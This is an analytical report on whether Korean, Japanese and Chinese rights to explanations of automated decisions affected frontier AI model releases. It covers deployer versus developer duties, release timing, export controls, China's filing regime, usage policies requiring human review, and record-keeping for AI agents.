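There is no sign that a right to an explanation has delayed the release in Korea or Japan of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The duties fall mostly on deployers, the businesses that use someone else's model in their own products or decisions. When developers have held back or withdrawn models, the documented reasons were hacking risks, export controls and the handling of users' data.

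### Who owes the explanation when a bank uses a foreign model?

Suppose a Korean bank screens loan applicants with an American company's model. The bank's software sends an application and the bank's lending criteria through the model's API, an interface that lets other software send the model text and get an answer back. The model recommends a refusal, and the bank's software emails the applicant.

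The bank is the controller because it decided to collect the data and use it for lending, so the applicant's claims under PIPA and the credit law are against the bank. The developer normally just processes text for the bank and may not know that a loan depended on it. The PIPC's August 2025 guide to generative AI is consistent with this. According to Shin & Kim's summary of the guide, companies that use a commercial model as a service, adapt a ready-made open model or build their own should honour requests for explanation, review or refusal once the system is in use.

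| Duty | Bank | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a fully automated decision (Korea, PIPA) | Yes | No |
| Prepare an explanation plan for high-impact AI (Korea, AI Basic Act) | Unclear | Unclear for a general-purpose model |
| Explain a significant automated decision (China, PIPL) | Yes | No |
| Tell people that AI helped to evaluate them, and answer questions (Japan, voluntary guidelines) | Yes | No, but it should tell business customers about the model's limits |
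| Assess and report the safety risks of very large models (Korea, AI Basic Act) | No | Yes, if the model meets three conditions |

The second row is unclear because the developer sold a general-purpose model, which the bank turned into a loan-screening tool by writing instructions. The bank may argue that it doesn't "provide" AI to anyone, so it's possible that neither company has to write the plan.

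Otherwise the split between the bank and the developer makes sense. The bank has the application and the criteria, and it can test the model by changing one fact in the application and running the model again. To explain a refusal, the developer would have to study the finances of an applicant it has no dealings with.

But the bank does depend on the developer for access to the same version of the model. If an applicant asks in June for an explanation of a refusal in March, and the developer retired the March version in May, the bank can no longer repeat the decision. A newer model might approve the same application, which wouldn't show why the old one refused it. The bank could run its tests on the day of the refusal and keep the results, or negotiate a contract that requires the developer to keep old versions available for some months. A large bank might get such a contract, but a small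 lender on standard terms probably can't.

In many products, a third company sits between the model's developer and the business that makes the decision. According to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the Korean company Channel Corp uses Claude in a customer-service platform that serves more than 230,000 companies in Korea, Japan and the United States. If one of those companies used the platform to reject a customer's claim for compensation, the customer would have to ask that company for reasons. Delaying Claude's release over one badly explained decision would affect all the other companies too, so it would be a strange way to enforce the customer's right to an explanation.

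### Did any recent model reach Korea or Japan late?

Korea, unlike Japan, has a statutory right to an explanation of automated decisions. If this right delayed releases, Korea should get new models later than Japan and the United States.

| Model | Release | Korea and Japan | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026, to all users | No separate date found | A version without some safeguards is only for approved organisations |
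| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Japan on the same day; no separate date found for Korea | Paid plans and the API |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September 2026 | No separate date found | Vetted security experts first |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11 November 2026, to developers, businesses and top-tier subscribers | Reported in both countries on the same day | Selected cyber defenders first, from late October |

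The evidence is best for Carbon, Google's most powerful model. 송 (2026), in *제미나이 4 카본, 앱·개발자·기업으로 확대…구글은 일반 업무엔 아르곤 권한다*, reported the wider release to Korean readers on 11 November, and HelenTech's *Google、先行公開していた「Gemini 4 Carbon」を開発者や AI Ultra ユーザー向けにも提供開始* (2026) reported it to Japanese readers the same day. For GPT-6.2, Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, describes a simultaneous release in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's coding tool and the API. すまほん!!'s *OpenAI、「GPT-6.2 Astra」を突如リリース！6.2 Solは低コストなのにClaude Fable 5.2に迫る超コスパに？* (2026) confirms that the models were available from the day they were announced.

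The delays that did happen had other causes. 정 (2026) reported in *구글, '제미나이 4' 공개⋯악용 우려에 일반 접근은 보류* that Google kept Argon from the general public at first because a more capable model is also more open to misuse. Anthropic similarly restricted access to one of two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

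A model can also arrive on time with features missing, so release dates alone can't show whether Korea is at a disadvantage. The evidence on features also suggests that it isn't. Google's voice model Gemini 4 Live, released on 2 December, brought voices with accents from six countries, including Korea, to the app, according to 송 (2026), in *제미나이 4 라이브, 개발자용 음성 2,000개 넘게 추가…앱엔 한국 억양도 들어왔다*. But one voice feature is weak evidence, and nobody seems to have compared the products feature by feature.

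A search of launch announcements and of technology news in Korea and Japan found no company or regulator that attributed a delay to explanation duties. Companies don't always publicise their reasons, so a developer could have dropped a product for Korean employers or lenders without saying why. The duties are also least likely to affect consumer launches, since a chatbot that helps someone with their homework isn't deciding anything about them.

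I would expect little effect on releases even if the duties applied to developers directly, because the Korean market is worth far more than the maximum fine of 30 million won. SBS Star's *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls* reported that Korea ranks 12th of 116 countries in Claude use per person. Google cut the price of its paid AI service in Korea by 40% around the launch of Gemini 4, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 챗GPT·클로드 추격할까…'제미나이4' 띄운 구글, 기술·가격·마케팅 총공세*. A company willing to discount this heavily is presumably not deterred by a fine of that size.

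### What has interrupted or burdened models in Korea?

The clearest interruption to frontier model access in 2026 came from the US government. The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over export control concerns, and that access resumed on 1 July. UPI describes the order as covering foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

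US officials were alarmed that a Korean telecoms company with suspected ties to China had received early access to Mythos, according to a Washington Post report that UPI cites. WIRED later identified the company as SK Telecom, which denies having such ties. The officials' concern had nothing to do with explanations. Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June, while the suspension was still in force.

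The best-known Korean intervention involved the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in Korea in February 2025 after the PIPC raised concerns about its handling of personal data. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent, and downloads resumed later that month. The dispute was about data transfers and the privacy policy, not explanations of automated decisions. The suspension applied only to the app. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a Korean company could still download the model and run it on its own computers.

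Foreign developers have since had milder trouble with their privacy policies. Digital Today reported that when the PIPC met with generative AI companies, its complaints included policies that users could read only after logging in and text that sounded like a translation. A company can fix these problems by changing a web page, without changing the model.

Korea's AI Basic Act does have duties aimed at frontier developers. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains that the safety duty in Article 32 applies only to systems that meet three conditions at once:

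- the developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Reaching the first figure would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. The developer of such a system must find, assess and reduce its risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article describes a duty to report and mentions no approval required before launch.

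This threshold would miss most of the software used to refuse loans. A bank's scoring model might need a tiny fraction of that computing power and still decide 100,000 applications a year. A frontier model could exceed the threshold even if no one used it to assess loan applications.

Large foreign AI companies without an address in Korea must also appoint a representative there to deal with the ministry, for example by submitting the safety results. That might eventually make it easier to serve a corrective order on a foreign developer, but it doesn't give someone who was refused a loan anyone to ask about the decision. The Act's labelling rules for AI-generated content are a more plausible cause of delay to a release, because a developer may have to change the product to add a label or watermark.

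The bank in the example faces practical obstacles before these duties matter. Rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet kept most banks from connecting to outside models until the Financial Services Commission began granting exemptions in 2024. Some companies also insist on keeping data in the region. Hanwha Solutions, for example, uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service to meet such requirements, according to Anthropic. If a Korean bank adopts a new model a year later than an American bank does, the network rules are a more likely reason than Article 37-2.

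### Why is China different?

In China, the state controls which models the public can use. In practice, the authorities expect a provider to complete its security assessment and filing before opening a chatbot to the public, so filing works much like a licence.

The assessment mostly concerns content. A chapter by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) describes a 2024 document from the national standards committee as the working guide to the assessment. The document covers matters such as lawful data sources and content security. It requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable, and the model must decline at least 95% of the test questions that it is supposed to refuse. A model could pass every test without being able to explain why a loan was refused.

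The CAC had 302 generative AI services on file at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and the total must have grown a good deal since. Filing hasn't stopped Chinese companies from launching services, though the figures don't show how long each company waited or how many gave up.

Under the same 2024 document, companies that build a public service on someone else's foundation model are to use one already on file. A Chinese bank therefore couldn't easily offer its customers a chatbot based on an unfiled foreign model. Chambers also notes that regulators watch for domestic companies that bring in foreign generative AI services without due process. Labels are also compulsory, both visible ones and ones hidden in the file.

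But OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to offer their models in mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese ones. Claude would therefore still be unavailable in mainland China if the government abolished its filing rules. Because both barriers apply at once, it's impossible to tell from launch dates how much either one matters. Neither is related to the right to an explanation in Article 24 of the PIPL.

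A bank that uses a Chinese model internally to screen applicants probably does not need its own filing but still owes those applicants an explanation. The strict control over releases and the right to an explanation therefore overlap little.

### Do developers' own rules help the applicant?

Developers can affect decisions about people by setting conditions on a model's use, without delaying its release. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets requirements for "high-risk" recommendations, including those about approving or denying credit, pricing insurance, ranking job candidates, and suspending or dismissing workers.

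Anthropic requires a bank that screens loan applicants with Claude to have a qualified person meaningfully review each recommendation before the bank acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation. The bank must also clearly tell applicants that it used AI, though it needn't name the model. Anthropic waives human review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for loan approvals.

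This protects some people more than the law does. An employer that ranks job applicants with Claude must tell them about the AI even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Korean law, as the ministry reads it, doesn't require employers to do so in that case.

However, the policy doesn't require the bank to give reasons. The human review that Anthropic requires also normally takes the decision outside Article 37-2 of PIPA, so the applicant learns that AI was involved but loses the right to ask what it did. The bank might argue that human review takes the decision outside the credit law too, because that law covers *automated* evaluations.

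PIPA can also protect applicants where Anthropic's requirements don't. Those requirements don't apply where the model only applies a fixed formula and exercises no judgement about the person. If the bank uses Claude to copy figures from payslips and a formula then makes the decision, the policy seems to require neither a reviewer nor a notice. But because no human is involved, the applicant has all the rights under PIPA, except where the small print has removed the right to refuse. I think this applicant is better off, provided they find out that they can ask.

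OpenAI has similar conditions. Its *Usage policies* (2025) ban the automation of high-stakes decisions "without human review" in sensitive areas, including employment, credit, insurance and housing. The clause doesn't mention telling the applicant. OpenAI's older *Business terms* (2023) made the customer "solely responsible" for using the outputs and checking that they were accurate and appropriate, with human review "as appropriate". A bank that signed those terms would have had little basis for referring a refused borrower to OpenAI for an explanation.

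Judging by the wording, East Asian law probably did not lead developers to write these rules. OpenAI's list for its agent includes migration, safety components of products and social scoring, and Anthropic bans most emotion recognition and the use of biometric data to infer someone's trade union membership. All of these categories come from the EU's AI Act. The policies apply to Korean and Japanese customers because the developers use one policy for most of the world.

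Anthropic tells customers to follow local law where it requires more than the policy does, so a Korean bank can't cite the policy as a reason for ignoring PIPA. Anthropic can warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off, but an applicant would find the policy hard to use because they have no contract with Anthropic and may never learn which model the bank used.

Developers' policies requiring human review don't help when a bank runs a model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use and has no rule on human review. The guide from Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission covers companies that adapt such models, and the Personal Information Protection Act applies to their decisions whichever model they use. Statutory duties on deployers are more reliable here than developers' policies, because a bank can't avoid them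 by switching models.

### Which step decides when an agent does the work?

An AI agent is a model that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose the bank's agent reads an applicant's payslips, looks up their employer, works out their yearly income, requests a credit score and compares everything with the bank's rules. It misreads one payslip and records a yearly income of 4.8 million won instead of 48 million. Every later step is correct, but the bank refuses the loan because the recorded income is below its minimum.

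The decision came at the last step, but the first step caused it. An explanation that gave only the criterion ("your income was below our minimum") would state the rule accurately but wouldn't help the applicant, who knows that their income is high enough. If the bank also gave the income figure it used, the applicant would see the mistake at once. But PIPA's decree would probably let the bank leave that figure out, as it would with the suspended courier's location records.

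At the November seminar on the AI Basic Act, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said that when an agent makes and acts on many judgments in a short time, it is hard to establish which step went wrong, 김 reported. Jeong wants the law to separate the roles of the model's developer and the company that runs the service, and wants companies to keep records that allow someone to reconstruct what happened. A model may also work well when the developer supplies it but develop a fault after an update, so the law would have to say who is responsible for such faults.

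Jeong was discussing accidents and compensation, but the same records would make explanations possible. For each application, the bank would keep the documents the agent read, the information it took from them, the responses it got from other systems, the model version and the name of anyone who approved a step. Staff could then correct the income figure, restart the agent from that point and see whether it approved the loan. This would be far more reliable than asking the agent why it had refused.

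Agents also make it harder to tell whether a decision was fully automated. The decision clearly still is if an employee only clicks "send" on the refusal letter. The answer is less obvious if the employee checked only the income figure, because that step mattered most to this applicant. Under the PIPC's test, the decision would probably still be fully automated, because the employee never considered whether to lend.

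Jeong points out that a human check at the end may come after the harm, while human approval at every step defeats the purpose of using an agent. Jeong suggests deciding in advance which actions an agent can't take without a person's approval. For a lender, sending a refusal is an obvious candidate, unlike looking up an employer's address. Jeong also wants the government to assess what any new rule would cost before the legislature passes it.

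Developers have so far left responsibility for agents' decisions to their customers. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through other software. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* prohibits customers from using its agent for automated decisions on credit, employment or insurance without human involvement. Neither rule specifies which of an agent's twenty steps a human must review, so a bank could comply by having someone glance at the last step and miss the payslip.
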